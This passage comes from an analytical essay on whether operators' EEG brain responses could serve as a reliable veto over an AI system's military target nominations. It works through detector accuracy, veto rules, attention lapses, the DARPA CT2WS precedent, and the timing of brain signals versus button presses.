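Ries and colleagues point out that an operator may see empty scenery, noncombatant civilians and insurgents, while the usual classifier only separates search targets from everything else. They therefore tested three categories with short video clips: moving people, moving objects that were not people, and people standing still. The AUC for each category was 0.91, 0.86 and 0.91 respectively. But none of the categories was "civilian" or "insurgent", and the differences between them were visually obvious. Movement also affects the EEG directly, so the classifier may have relied partly on how the clips looked.

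In their eye-tracking study, Li and colleagues tested a finer distinction. They illustrate the idea with people and cars, an example from a 2022 experiment by Wang and colleagues, but their own tasks used three pairs of objects that look alike from above. The pair closest to a military question, civil and non-civil aircraft, had the lowest balanced accuracy, at 64% with EEG alone and 69% with eye data added.

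Those averages combine two abilities, rejecting irrelevant pictures and telling the aircraft apart. The published figures imply that, with EEG alone, the computer put 57% of the aircraft in the right category and labelled about 21% of the other pictures as aircraft. In 1,000 pictures with 60 aircraft, that would mean 34 correct labels and about 195 false ones. Adding eye data nearly halved the false labels but raised the share of correctly labelled aircraft only to 59%, so it helped much more with rejecting irrelevant pictures than with telling the aircraft apart.

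Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which P300 responses to different kinds of search target differed in size but not significantly in timing. Size is an unreliable clue to the kind of target because it also changes with how visible the object is and how busy the viewer is. In their own recordings, the responses to the two kinds of aircraft began to differ only 24 milliseconds after the picture appeared. That is too early for the viewer to have recognised either kind, so some of the difference probably comes from simple visual differences between the pictures.

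### What a single picture leaves out

Telling civil from military aircraft, even perfectly, would be a judgement about shape, but whether a target is lawful often depends on conduct or status. Koecke lists the groups that a soldier must distinguish: regular combatants, irregular forces, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and all other civilians. People in the last two groups may wear the same clothes and carry the same things, and a person may move from one group to the other within a day.

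Surrender, injury and medical status raise similar problems. Raised hands may be visible in a single frame, but a soldier walking over to surrender may look like one who is advancing. A wounded soldier on the ground may look like a sniper. Medical staff may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, so a viewer searching for armed people would react to them too. A few more seconds of video or a radio message could settle such cases.

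A brain-signal veto is best suited to cases where the AI has misidentified an object, such as mistaking a farm trailer for a rocket launcher, because a clear picture may be all the operator needs to see the error. It is much less useful when the AI has identified the object correctly but attacking it would still be unlawful.

Koecke quotes an example of this second kind from a 2014 article by the robotics researcher Noel Sharkey. A man without a uniform shoots a wolf with a rifle because it took one of his goats. An army platoon is nearby, and the soldiers may take him for an attacker.

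Suppose the drone's AI nominates this man, and the operator sees him for a fifth of a second with the rifle at his shoulder. The attack goes ahead whether the operator is looking for wrong nominations or for genuine enemies. In the first case, the operator sees nothing wrong and produces no response. In the second, the operator sees an armed man and produces a strong P300, which Marathe and colleagues' scoring would have counted as a hit.

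In principle, the operator's background knowledge could help. An operator who knew that local herders shoot wolves might react differently to the same picture, and the P300 might reflect that. But people could recognise the search targets in these experiments by sight, so the results don't show how well a detector would pick up such a judgement.

### A slower look at the same picture

A defender of the veto could correctly reply that replacing the electrodes with a button would not help when the facts that make a target unlawful are missing from the picture. A person could study the picture for ten seconds and still not find them.

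More time does not even guarantee a better judgement of what is visible. *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) warns that fast, automatic reasoning joins fragments of information into a story about causes and intentions, so people loading muckrakes onto a truck might seem to be loading rifles. Automatic reasoning also tends to accept suggestions, such as a target proposed by a computer. An operator with ten seconds to decide could still fail to question the first impression. Koecke likewise accepts that soldiers who decide consciously may miss important facts when they have to act quickly.

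But the muckrakes are in the picture, and an operator who looks longer may notice the prongs. The reply therefore fails for details that are visible but easy to miss.

It also fails if the slower person can do more than look at one picture. Koecke points out that a soldier who fires by conscious command can hesitate, reflect and observe the surroundings. The drone operator could replay the video and see the wolf, call the platoon, or wait for the man to lower the rifle. A button is better than a brain signal unless the system's designers have ruled out all of these options.

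A person can also answer that the picture isn't enough to decide. A low-confidence EEG score doesn't reliably mean the same thing. Marathe and colleagues found no significant difference in button-press performance between high- and low-confidence responses, so low confidence was not a reliable sign that the volunteer had made a mistake. It is even less likely to reveal the mistake about the man with the rifle, because the operator may feel sure of what the picture shows.

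## Turning a detector into a veto

The detector scores each picture, and a veto needs a rule that turns the score into a decision. The same score can count for or against an attack, depending on what the operator is looking for.

### Three possible rules

| Rule | What the operator looks for | What stops the attack | Effect of a lapse of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Genuine enemy vehicles | No response | The attack stops |
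| Objection | Wrong nominations | A response | The attack goes ahead |
| Error | Whether the AI's label fits the object | An error-related potential | The attack goes ahead |

A lapse, such as a blink, a glance at another screen or a moment of drowsiness, leaves no response to the picture in the recording. The confirmation rule treats a missing response as a refusal, so the lapse does not endanger the people on the ground, but the objection and error rules treat it as consent. Lapses are likely in this kind of work because people who watch for rare signals tend to get worse at it over time. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025) call this decline robust in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*.

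Under the confirmation rule, a brain response can release a weapon, as in Koecke's Mode B, but only if a machine has also nominated the object. This is dangerous because the computer may count the operator's startled response to the trailer as approval.

The error rule uses a different signal, the error-related potential, which depends on a mismatch between what happened and what the viewer thinks should have happened. The screen therefore has to show the AI doing something that could be wrong. In the drone case, the screen might show the picture of the trailer first and the label "rocket launcher" half a second later. The label would give the computer a clear start time, but the operator would need to have recognized the trailer before the label appeared.

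Such a signal can be hard to interpret. In *You Have Reached Your Destination*, volunteers watched a virtual robot move towards a target location, and the researchers compared brain responses to moves that reached the target with responses to other correct moves. They note that moves reaching the target were less frequent and might also have seemed more important, and that either could change the brain response. A wrong label from a good AI is likewise both a mistake and a rare event, so a classifier trained on wrong labels might learn to detect surprise. The error rule would then be a slower version of the objection rule.

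The same study cites evidence that the size of the P300 depends on how large a reward is. If the operator's unit has been hunting one launcher for days, a picture of it might evoke a strong P300, and under the objection rule the system would spare the launcher.

### A worked example with a thousand nominations

Suppose an AI nominates 1,000 objects, 100 of them wrongly. The system uses the objection rule, and its designers set the threshold to catch 95 of the 100 wrong nominations. How many of the 900 correct nominations does the system also block?

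The answer depends on how far apart the two sets of scores lie. Assume, as in the earlier conversion table, that both follow bell curves of equal width. Measure scores in units of that width, with the average for correct nominations at 0 and the average for wrong nominations at $d'$. If we draw one score from each set, the difference between them has an average of $d'$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

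$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. For an AUC of 0.90, $d'/\sqrt{2}$ is 1.282, so $d'$ is 1.812.

To catch 95% of wrong nominations, the threshold has to be 1.645 units below their average, at $1.812-1.645=0.167$. Correct nominations are blocked when they score above that point, and their share is

$$1-\Phi(d'-1.645)=1-\Phi(0.167)\approx 0.43$$

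or about 390 of the 900. The table repeats the calculation for two other AUCs and rounds the results.

| AUC | $d'$ | Threshold | Correct nominations blocked | Wrong nominations as a share of everything blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 2.66 | 1.01 | 140 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 0.17 | 390 | 20% |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | −0.45 | 610 | 14% |

The AUCs are illustrative, since nobody has measured one for this task. The highest matches the San Diego classifier's median within a single session. The lowest is near the best result in an international competition to decode RSVP recordings, about 0.82 (Cecotti, 2014, *Single-Trial Classification of ERPs in RSVP Tasks Using Supervised Spatial Filtering*).

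In all three rows, the veto cuts wrong attacks from 100 to 5, but most of the objects it blocks are legitimate targets, even at an AUC of 0.97. A commander may therefore want a higher threshold. If the threshold is set so that the system blocks only 5% of correct nominations, or 45 objects, it misses about 16 of the 100 wrong ones at an AUC of 0.97, 43 at 0.90 and 68 at 0.80.

If its detector has the same AUC, the confirmation rule also blocks about 140, 390 or 610 legitimate attacks when it lets through 5 of the 100 wrong nominations, because the two bell curves have only swapped places. The choice between the rules therefore depends on what AUC each can reach and on what happens when attention lapses.

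Suppose the operator's attention lapses for one picture in ten, and the scores for those pictures look as if no search target had appeared. If the AUC is 0.97 for the other pictures, the objection rule lets through about 13 wrong nominations instead of 5. The confirmation rule still lets through 5, but it blocks about 210 legitimate attacks instead of 140.

### Why search targets have to be rare

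The confirmation rule looks safer on these figures, but it is unlikely to reach the same AUC. Cecotti, Eckstein and Giesbrecht write in *Single-trial classification of neural responses evoked in rapid serial visual presentation* that the P300 gets larger when search targets make up a smaller share of the pictures or when more non-targets come before them. They cite earlier work suggesting that the time between targets explains much of this. Lees and colleagues repeat a suggestion that targets should make up less than 10% of the pictures, citing *Impact of target probability on single-trial EEG target detection* by Cecotti, Sato-Reinhold and colleagues (2011).

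Ten percent is a guideline, and detectors have worked with somewhat more frequent targets. In *Method for enhancing single-trial P300 detection*, Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2017) still found a clear difference between the average responses to targets and other pictures when one picture in eight showed a target. But under the confirmation rule, 900 of the 1,000 nominations are search targets, so the operator expects to see a launcher each time.

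In such a stream, the trailer is the rare item. It might evoke a larger response than the launchers around it, and that response would count as approval under the confirmation rule. This worry is realistic because rare pictures of unarmed people also evoked a clear response in the Army experiment.

Viewers also respond faster and make more errors when targets are frequent, according to *Effect of target probability on pre-stimulus brain activity* (Di Russo, 2016), because they start closer to the point of responding. An operator who has just seen twenty launchers may mistake the trailer for another one.

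The designers could make launchers rare again by adding filler pictures without launchers. For 900 correct nominations to make up 10% of the stream, they would need 9,000 pictures in all, including 8,000 fillers. At five pictures a second, the viewing time would rise from just over three minutes to half an hour. The fillers would also have to show objects that resemble launchers. If they showed empty fields, the operator might respond to anything with wheels, and the detector could score well without distinguishing launchers from trailers.

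The objection rule is the better arrangement because wrong nominations are already rare. At 10%, they are at the suggested limit, and a more accurate AI would make them rarer still. But people also miss more of what they seldom see. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 volunteers doing a visual search task found 58% of the targets when half the trials contained one, but only 40% when a tenth did.

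This drop seems to have occurred because the volunteers were less willing to answer "yes" when targets were rare, not because they perceived targets less well. They also gave fewer false alarms when targets were rare, correctly rejecting 99.6% of the trials without a target, compared with 98% when targets were common. Applying the formula for $d'$ from the previous section to these averages gives about 2.4 for rare targets and 2.3 for common ones, so the volunteers could tell whether a target was present about equally well in both conditions.

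The experiment did not use EEG, so it does not show whether this reluctance would also affect a brain signal. If the P300 marks the moment of decision, as in one influential account, an operator who is slow to conclude that something is a mistake will produce fewer responses to mistakes. Rarity would then make each response stronger, but a smaller share of wrong nominations would produce one. The operator could therefore become a less attentive check as the AI improves and makes fewer mistakes.

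*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward diminishes the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets that rarely appear. An armed force could apply this by crediting operators for every wrong nomination they catch, although an incentive to object might also increase false alarms.

### A brain signal that filtered a machine's alarms

The nearest precedent for any of these rules is DARPA's Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System, a programme that began in 2008. It was meant to help soldiers spot people and vehicles approaching from a distance. A tripod-mounted camera covered a 120-degree field of view, and software picked out anything that might be a threat. An operator in an EEG cap then viewed these selections at about ten images a second, and the computer used the operator's brain responses to identify which ones mattered.

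HRL Laboratories developed the sensing and EEG technology, according to the company's *DARPA Announces Success of Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS)* (2011). In a patent filing by Khosla, Huber and Bhattacharyya of HRL, software labels small cut-outs of the scene as static or moving and arranges them into RSVP sets. The computer then calculates an EEG score and classifies each cut-out as containing something of interest or not.

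DARPA published the main results in *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012). The camera and software alone produced 810 false alarms an hour, many from things like birds and swaying branches, and adding the operator reduced this to five. DARPA gives the successful recognition rate as 91%, but elsewhere in the same statement as "up to 91 percent".

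The "total of 2,304 target events per hour" in the statement probably includes both real and false events, not just real threats. Dividing 810 and 5 false alarms by 2,304 gives 35% and 0.2%, the rates MIT Technology Review reported for before and after the reduction. It also says that participants reviewed recorded footage from military test sites, so these numbers do not come from soldiers facing a live threat.

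This was a confirmation rule, under which the system kept an event proposed by the software only if the operator's brain responded to it. The rule suited the job because the software was wrong so often, and a real person or vehicle was likely to stand out among hundreds of birds and branches. DARPA does not say how many events were real, but *Multirapid Serial Visual Presentation Framework for EEG-Based Target Detection* (Lin, Zeng and colleagues, 2017) describes threat images in the system as extremely rare.

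Laboratory recordings from the programme had more frequent targets, though the descriptions differ. *Spectral Transfer Learning Using Information Geometry for a User-Independent Brain-Computer Interface* gives one target for every nine background clips. *Deep Learning Models for EEG-based Rapid Serial Visual Presentation Event Classification* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2018) reports that 80% of the recordings came from non-targets, which would mean one target for every four non-targets.

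The fall from 810 false alarms to 5 is much larger than single brain responses usually allow. Under the bell-curve assumption, a detector would need an AUC above 0.99 to keep 91% of real events while passing only 5 of the 810 false alarms. On the programme's laboratory recordings, the best classifier that Zhang, Mao and colleagues tested reached an AUC of 0.895 on people it had not trained on. At that AUC, a detector set to keep 91% of real events would pass about 270 false alarms. At an AUC of 0.97, it would still pass about 75.

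DARPA did not explain the difference in its statement. Personal calibration would have helped, and swaying branches may be easier to reject than the buildings and plants in the laboratory clips. An operator could also have seen each event three times in an hour, because one pass through 2,304 events takes about 19 minutes at the laboratory rate of two clips a second.

The result is good evidence that a person's EEG can remove a machine's false alarms, but it doesn't transfer easily to a veto over a modern targeting system. Confirmation worked because few of the machine's detections were real targets, which is no longer true if the AI is right nine times out of ten. The consequences of an error also differ. The earlier system's output was a warning, so when it failed to filter out a bird, a soldier could look again.

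### Combining the operator with other evidence

If EEG alone is too weak, a system could combine it with other information. The Army's HIVE project, the source of the armed-and-unarmed experiment, developed a method for merging the outputs of several detectors and used it to combine computer vision, EEG and button presses.

The method, which Marathe and colleagues call dynamic belief fusion, divides each detector's belief about an object into three parts: "target", "not a target", and "could be either", which measures the detector's uncertainty. A detector's past precision (the share of its detections that were correct) at a given score becomes its belief in "target". The gap between that precision and an ideal detector's becomes "could be either", and the rest becomes "not a target".

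A rule from probability theory, Dempster's rule, then combines the detectors. For two of them it multiplies each pair of beliefs, adds up the products that support the same conclusion, discards the contradictions and rescales the rest:

$$m(A)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{X\cap Y=A}m_1(X)\,m_2(Y)$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two detectors' beliefs, and $N$ is the sum of the products of beliefs that don't contradict each other. The rule assumes that the detectors provide independent evidence.

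Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI's beliefs about the trailer are 0.8 for "launcher", 0.1 for "not a launcher" and 0.1 for "either". The operator's EEG suggests doubt, with 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The products supporting "launcher" add up to 0.50, those supporting "not a launcher" to 0.12, and "either" gets 0.04. After rescaling, the combined belief is 0.76 for "launcher" and 0.18 against. The system would still attack the trailer, even though the operator's EEG correctly favored "not a launcher".

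Marathe and colleagues' own tests show how a strong detector can dominate. They first combined eight computer-vision detectors on a standard set of photographs. Fusion improved only slightly on the best detector, which they attribute to that detector being so much better than the others. When they left it out, fusion brought a significant gain, with a mean average precision (a measure of how well a system ranks real objects above false ones) of 0.341, compared with 0.283 for the next-best fusion method. A modern targeting AI combined with a single EEG response would probably resemble the case with one dominant detector.

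Fusion of this kind is useful for sorting pictures, where the aim is to be right as often as possible. It isn't a veto, because a veto must be able to stop an attack even when all the other evidence favours it. If the designers give the EEG that power, the drawbacks in the worked example return.

Computer vision can also help without adding its own target classification to the decision. Lin and colleagues used an image-recognition network only to measure how complex each picture was. Complex pictures evoked a smaller P300 in their 19 volunteers, so they trained separate EEG classifiers for pictures of high, medium and low complexity. For each new picture, the matching classifier got half the weight and the other two got a quarter each. This worked significantly better than a standard classifier. Complexity doesn't indicate whether a picture shows a target, so an AI's false detection of a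 launcher couldn't outweigh the operator's response through this measure.

### Showing each picture again

Another way to strengthen the signal is to show every picture several times and average the scores. If the errors in $k$ scores are independent, averaging multiplies $d'$ by $\sqrt{k}$. If they share a correlation of $\rho$, the gain is smaller:

$$d'_k=d'\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

However many scores the system averages, $d'$ can't grow by more than a factor of $1/\sqrt{\rho}$.

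Cecotti and colleagues tested repetition with ten volunteers, who looked for people in scenes from a war game. Each sequence contained ten different pictures, one of which showed a person. The researchers kept the total viewing time at half a second per picture and varied how they divided it among repetitions. The table compares their results with the formula's predictions for independent errors.

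| Pictures a second | Showings of each | AUC from one response | Predicted AUC after averaging | Measured AUC after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.793 | – | 0.793 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.830 | 0.91 | 0.897 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.823 | 0.95 | 0.925 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.853 | 0.99 | 0.967 |

In the worked example, raising the AUC from 0.793 to 0.967 would reduce the number of blocked legitimate attacks from about 620 to 150. Viewing 1,000 nominations would take a little over eight minutes either way. The measured values are slightly below the prediction, which a correlation of about 0.12 to 0.16 would explain. One likely reason is that a person who is hard to see the first time is also hard to see the fifth time.

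Some of the gain may come from the design. The pictures always repeated in the same order, and each set contained exactly one person, so volunteers who had spotted the person knew when the next showing would come. The classifiers for the faster streams also had more recordings to learn from, but this cannot explain why they classified single responses so well. When the researchers trained every classifier on the same number of recordings, the AUC from one response was still higher at ten pictures a second (0.835) than at two (0.707), whereas in other experiments performance fell as speed rose. The researchers say they don't know whether the benefit would last through sessions of several hours.

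Expecting a picture can also weaken the response to it. Lin and colleagues showed eight people three streams of pictures side by side, with the second and third repeating the first after delays of 0.75 and 1.5 seconds. When viewers spotted a target in the first stream, they looked to the second and waited for it there, then did the same with the third. The AUC rose from 0.926 with one view to 0.946 with two, but only to 0.952 with three. In the recordings shown in the paper, the third P300 was smaller and later than the first two. Lin and colleagues suggest varying the delay so that viewers can't predict when the picture will return.

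Their method has another cost, because while following one target around the screen, the viewer misses eight or nine new pictures. If a share $p$ of the pictures are targets, the chance that at least one falls among the $N$ missed pictures is

$$P_{\text{miss}}=1-(1-p)^{N}$$

When 10% of nominations are wrong, this is 57% to 61%, and when 1% are wrong, it is 8% to 9%. The experiment avoided the problem by never putting targets close together. Simply repeating the whole stream is therefore a better choice for a veto.

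### Adding more viewers

Several people could watch the same stream, and the system could average their scores. The formula above still applies, with $k$ as the number of viewers. If each viewer alone had an AUC of 0.80 and their errors were independent, eight viewers together would reach 0.99. In the worked example, the system would then block about 40 legitimate attacks instead of 610.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because everyone sees the same picture. With a correlation of 0.5, the same eight people would reach an AUC of only 0.87, and the system would still block about 470 legitimate attacks. Adding more viewers would hardly help, because the AUC could never exceed 0.88.

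Using several viewers protects well against one person's lapses. If one blinks or looks away, the others will probably still see the trailer. Extra viewers help less when the picture itself is hard to make out. In Baker and colleagues' dark scenes, when the AI was wrong, the EEG of eight people was only modestly more accurate than that of two.

### Sending doubtful cases to slow review

The system could pass each blocked object to a person who studies it for ten seconds, rather than sparing it for good. At an AUC of 0.90, the objection rule blocks 390 correct nominations and 95 wrong ones out of 1,000, and reviewing all 485 takes about 81 minutes. The review takes 39 minutes at an AUC of 0.97 and almost two hours at 0.80. Reviewing all 1,000 objects this way would take 2 hours and 47 minutes.

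If the reviewers made no mistakes, this would recover all the legitimate attacks that the veto had blocked. It would not catch the five wrong nominations that the detector missed, because nobody would look at them again. In the drone case, with one wrong nomination among forty, a detector with an AUC of 0.90 would send about 18 objects to review. Reviewing them would take three minutes, compared with eight seconds for the original stream.

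The system could instead send only the scores closest to the threshold, but that would miss confident errors like those in the Army experiment.

### When the operator and the AI make the same mistake

These remedies all remove noise from the score, so they do not help when the operator sees the trailer clearly but mistakes it for a launcher.

Suppose that 10 of the 100 wrong nominations look exactly like real launchers and produce the same brain responses, and that repetition and extra viewers have made the detector perfect on the other 90. To catch 95 in all, the system has to block five of the ten lookalikes. Since it can't tell them from real launchers, it also has to block half of the legitimate attacks, or 450. If the designers won't accept that, all ten lookalikes may get through.

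The AI and the operator are likely to share some mistakes because the same features can mislead both. A trailer carrying a long tube looks like a launcher to software and to people. Cluttered or complex pictures may also cause trouble for both. Image-recognition software probably makes more mistakes on them, and Lin and colleagues found that they weaken the P300.

The AI can also cause the operator's mistake. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and pay less attention to evidence against it. An operator who knows that the AI is usually right will expect every picture to show a launcher. Under the objection rule, this expectation makes the trailer less likely to seem wrong. The confirmation rule protects against inattention, but an operator who expects a launcher may still see one in the picture and produce the response that releases the weapon.

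Baker and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for optimism, since the AI's mistakes seem to have swayed the volunteers' button presses more than their brain responses. But the EEG decisions still contained many errors, so the AI's mistakes may influence brain responses too.

The display could hide the AI's label and confidence, but an operator would still know that the AI had nominated every picture in the stream. Mixing in similar objects that the AI had not nominated would remove that clue. These protections can't work with the error rule, because the operator has to see the AI's verdict to produce an error-related potential.

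Designers could also plant pictures of targets known to be wrongly nominated, to check that the operator was still responding to mistakes. At five pictures a second, with one in twenty planted, a planted picture would appear every four seconds. If the detector catches 95% of mistakes when the operator is attentive, it would miss two in a row only one time in 400, so two consecutive misses would be a good reason to suspend attacks.

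Marathe and colleagues studied another possible warning, the alpha rhythm, by comparing its strength with the hit rates of 17 people searching for objects in office pictures. How closely the two were correlated was related to how well each person did overall. But they measured both over three-minute windows, and the drone operator finishes in eight seconds. Planted pictures would reveal lapses sooner, but they would still miss some. An operator who glances away for one second misses five pictures, and if the planted ones are four seconds apart, there is a three-in-four chance that none of the five is planted.

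## Time saved, awareness and the comparison with a button

The operator in the drone case could press a button on noticing the farm trailer. People have often moved their finger by the time a computer can use their brain response, because the computer has to wait for the response to unfold. This weakens the usual argument for electrodes, which is that the brain responds before the finger moves.

### A timeline for one picture

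In *Development of a 'Game with a Purpose'* (Rexwinkle, Lieberman and colleagues, 2019), seven people watched five pictures a second and squeezed a switch when they saw a search target. The average P300 appeared about 400 milliseconds after the target, and the average squeeze came at about 500. In the armed-person experiment by Marathe and colleagues, the P300 was largest between 400 and 800 milliseconds. The median button press came at 515 milliseconds, or 603 when unarmed people also appeared.

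The classifier in that experiment used brain activity from the whole second after each picture, so a typical button press came 400 to 485 milliseconds before the computer had all the data it needed.

A shorter recording window gives a faster but less accurate answer. In the table, the accuracy for each window comes from Zhang and colleagues' recordings, described earlier, and the press times come from the armed-person experiment. The 20 milliseconds allowed for the calculation and the command is an assumption. The hit rates come from the earlier bell-curve conversion.

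| End of recording window | AUC | Hit rate at 10% false alarms | Time saved against a 515 ms press | Time saved against a 603 ms press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 0.81 | 48% | 195 ms | 283 ms |
| 400 ms | 0.88 | 65% | 95 ms | 183 ms |
| 500 ms | 0.91 | 73% | −5 ms | 83 ms |

This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people, pictures and speeds. But it suggests that EEG is at most one or two tenths of a second faster than a typical button press, unless the designers accept a detector that misses about half of the search targets.

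The button press was also more accurate than the brain-signal classifier. In the easier condition of the armed-person experiment, the volunteers' presses had a median $d'$ of 4.25, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 97% at a 1% false-alarm rate. The classifier's AUC on the same pictures was roughly 0.97, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 63% at the same false-alarm rate.

Under the objection rule, EEG is more likely to save time when nobody objects, because the system has to wait long enough to be sure that no objection is coming. Some button presses are slow, and Marathe and colleagues counted any press up to a second after the picture. Waiting 520 milliseconds for a brain signal instead of a full second for a press saves about half a second.

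The brain-signal veto saves that half-second once per stream, not once per picture, because the system can score earlier pictures while later ones are on the screen. At five pictures a second, the last of the forty appears after 7.8 seconds. The brain-signal veto would be complete at about 8.3 seconds and the button veto at about 8.8. If the operator first has to calibrate the system for ten minutes, it would take 1,200 such streams to make up that time.

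The brain signal saves much more time when the alternative is a considered judgement. Baker and colleagues gave their volunteers 2.5 seconds for each object, about two seconds longer than the signal takes. Compared with the ten-second review imagined earlier, the signal saves about nine and a half seconds. But nearly all of that saving comes from giving the operator less time to think, and a quick button press would save almost as much.

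### Which picture a press refers to

EEG has a clearer advantage when pictures arrive quickly. At ten pictures a second, about five more have appeared by the time the operator presses the button, and reaction times vary by more than the gap between pictures. Canady, Files and Marathe, in *Using a Regression Method for Estimating Performance*, say that nobody can match a press to its image with certainty in such streams.

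The computer can still estimate how likely each picture is to have caused the press. One method gives picture $i$ the share

$$A(S_i,T)=\frac{f(T-S_i)}{\sum_j f(T-S_j)}$$

where $T$ is the time of the press, $S_i$ is the time when picture $i$ appeared, and $f$ describes how often people take a given time to respond. If the trailer gets 0.52 and the launcher before it gets 0.48, the computer has little reason to choose one over the other.

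Marathe and colleagues used simulations to measure how much this ambiguity matters. They took the target timings and reaction times from an experiment in which 15 people watched two short clips a second. They generated button presses for simulated viewers with every combination of hit rate and false-alarm rate, from 0 to 100% in steps of one percentage point. To simulate faster streams, they moved the clips closer together and left the reaction times unchanged.

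The table shows how far each scoring method's estimate of the hit rate was typically from the true value.

| How the method scores a press | 2 a second | 4 a second | 10 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hit if it comes within a second after a target | 28.0 points | 44.7 points | 51.8 points |
| Shared among the possible pictures | 1.6 points | 10.6 points | 26.0 points |
| Assigned to the likeliest picture | 1.2 points | 8.0 points | 21.7 points |
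| Regression on all the presses together | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |

The first row understates how well the simplest method usually works, because the simulations included very unrealistic viewers, such as people who press for most non-targets. The method works well when false presses are rare.

Marathe and colleagues' regression method finds the hit rate and false-alarm rate that best explain all the presses in a session. It measures a person's performance very well, but it requires knowing which pictures contained targets, and it doesn't identify the picture behind a particular press. A veto requires identifying that picture without knowing beforehand which nominations are wrong.

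A simpler calculation shows how matching a button veto to the right picture gets harder as pictures appear faster. It assumes that reaction times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, and that the computer assigns each press to the picture that best fits the average reaction time. The computer would then choose correctly 99% of the time at two pictures a second, 79% at four, 68% at five and 38% at ten. Real reaction times have a longer tail of slow responses, so the true accuracy could be lower.

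A crude remedy is to let one press stop the attack on every object shown in the preceding second, which means five objects at five pictures a second. The volunteers whose reaction times went into the simulations pressed for roughly 86% of the targets. By comparison, an EEG detector with an AUC of 0.90, set to catch the same share, would flag about ten of the forty pictures in the drone case.

So the button could be the more selective veto, provided the operator rarely presses by mistake and presses as reliably at five pictures a second as those volunteers did at two. At ten pictures a second, a press would cover ten pictures and the button would lose this advantage.

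The two signals could also work together, with the press showing that the operator objected to something and the EEG suggesting which picture it was. If the detector has an AUC of 0.90 and its errors are independent of the press, the picture the operator meant would have the highest score of the five about 74% of the time. That would help decide which object to review first, but keeping all five on hold would be safer.

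### What EEG adds to a press

Marathe and colleagues also compared the two signals directly. Eighteen people wearing electrodes watched photographs of offices at five a second. They looked for one kind of object at a time, such as chairs or doors, and pressed a button when they saw it. The researchers scored each press by how closely its timing matched the person's usual reaction time, and tested three EEG classifiers on the same pictures.

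They scored each signal by average precision, the ranking measure from the previous section. Averaged over five of the volunteers and all five kinds of object, the button press scored 0.389 and the best EEG classifier, which used the xDAWN filter, scored 0.264. The other two classifiers scored 0.175 and 0.151. The press did better than every EEG classifier for every kind of object.

The researchers then combined these human signals with four computer-vision detectors, using the dynamic belief fusion described in the previous section. The combined system had to locate the objects as well as recognise that they were present, so its scores aren't comparable with the ones above.

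| Information used | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Computer vision alone | 0.309 |
| With the best EEG classifier | 0.320 |
| With button presses | 0.322 |
| With the best EEG classifier and button presses | 0.324 |
| With all three EEG classifiers and button presses | 0.303 |

EEG alone helped about as much as the button, but it added almost nothing when combined with the button. Adding the two weaker EEG classifiers made the result worse than computer vision alone. The test left little room for improvement, because even a perfect human signal, which would have removed every detection from pictures without the object, would have raised the score only to 0.385.

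These results do not rule out a benefit from EEG when the button press is wrong, as it was for some planes in the San Diego experiment and some objects in Baker and colleagues' dark scenes, but that benefit would not come from speed.

### Whether the signal comes before awareness

Koecke's case against Mode B depends on the claim that the brain signal comes before awareness, so the soldier cannot stop the shot. Koecke cites an article by the legal scholar Gregor Noll for the claim about awareness, and works on ethics and responsibility for the claim that the soldier has no opportunity to intervene. None of these citations is to an experiment that measured when awareness begins.

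Neuroscientists disagree about how the P300 relates to awareness. Some think it marks the moment when something becomes conscious. Bowman, Filetti and colleagues (2013), in *Subliminal Salience Search Illustrated*, argue that the brain compares each item in a fast stream with what matters to the person, mostly without awareness. When it finds a match, attention strengthens the item and usually brings it into awareness, producing a P300.

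Fifteen students watched streams of names at seven or eight a second. Each stream contained the student's own name, a false name the student had chosen and was looking for, or one of two irrelevant names. The false name and the student's own name evoked clear P300s. The irrelevant names evoked much smaller responses, even though they appeared many times during the experiment.

The experiment also shows a problem with using brain signals as a veto. The students were not looking for their own names, yet those names evoked a strong brain response. An operator might likewise respond to a vehicle because it resembles one from home.

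Others think that the P300 reflects something people do with a perception after they become aware of it. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* makes this case about experiments in which people have to report what they see. It argues that researchers can easily confuse the brain activity involved in preparing the report with the activity of perceiving.

*Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception* describes the main evidence, from experiments by Pitts and colleagues. People saw two kinds of stimulus but had to respond to only one. Only the relevant kind evoked a strong P300, although people later said they had seen the irrelevant kind too. A brain response earlier than the P300 distinguished seen from unseen stimuli of both kinds.

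The researchers' awareness check has a weakness because people answered the questionnaire about the irrelevant stimuli only after a block of 600 trials. Their answers probably relied on general memories of things they had seen several minutes earlier. Later experiments avoided asking for reports. *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts* found that the P3b, the later, task-related part of the P300, did not change with how consciously people perceived a stimulus. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from inside the skull, warns that researchers can mistake activity that follows a conscious experience for the experience itself.

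Neither view supports Koecke's order of events, because the P300 and awareness arrive together under the first and awareness comes first under the second. Nieuwenhuis, Aston-Jones and Cohen propose that the P300 reflects the brain's response to the outcome of an internal decision, which would also place it after that decision, though the decision is not necessarily conscious.

On the first view, a detector that relied only on the first 300 milliseconds might still act before the operator became aware of the object. But it would be inaccurate, and a detector that waited half a second or more to improve its accuracy would usually act after the operator was aware.

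Koecke's objection still applies in a different form. The operator may be aware of the object but has not chosen to produce a P300 and has had no time to think about the object. An operator who presses a button after half a second has also had little time to think, but at least intends to press it.

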